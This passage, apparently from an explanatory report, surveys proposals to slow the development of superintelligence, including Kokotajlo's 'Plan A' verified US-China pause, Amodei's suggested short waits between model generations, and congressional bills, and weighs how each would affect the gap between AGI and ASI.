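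The group itself wants a slowdown. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the group's proposal, Plan A, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, and each could verify what the other was doing. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. Under the plan, AI would reach the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, and development would then pause while researchers worked on alignment. If they hadn't solved it, the pause could continue indefinitely.

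In Plan A, the gap between a strict form of AGI and ASI lasts several years because people choose to wait, even if little research remains. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to make ASI safe, since developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. Plan A puts the chance of something like this scenario happening at only 5–20%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests a much shorter wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If it took four such models to get from automated coding to ASI, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. That would nearly double the one-year gap in the 2025 forecast but make little difference to a gap of 30 years.

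Bills in Congress could have larger effects. A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None of these proposals is law, and most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the step from general AI to ASI takes about a year, companies could build ASI before the limits applied.

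A slowdown could also make the final step faster if the agreement behind it collapsed. In the interview, Kokotajlo points out that the world would keep building computers during a pause, so countries that abandoned the agreement would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. Plan A proposes that countries destroy the data centers built since the deal if it collapses. They would have to agree to this in advance, and then do it just as they stopped trusting one another.
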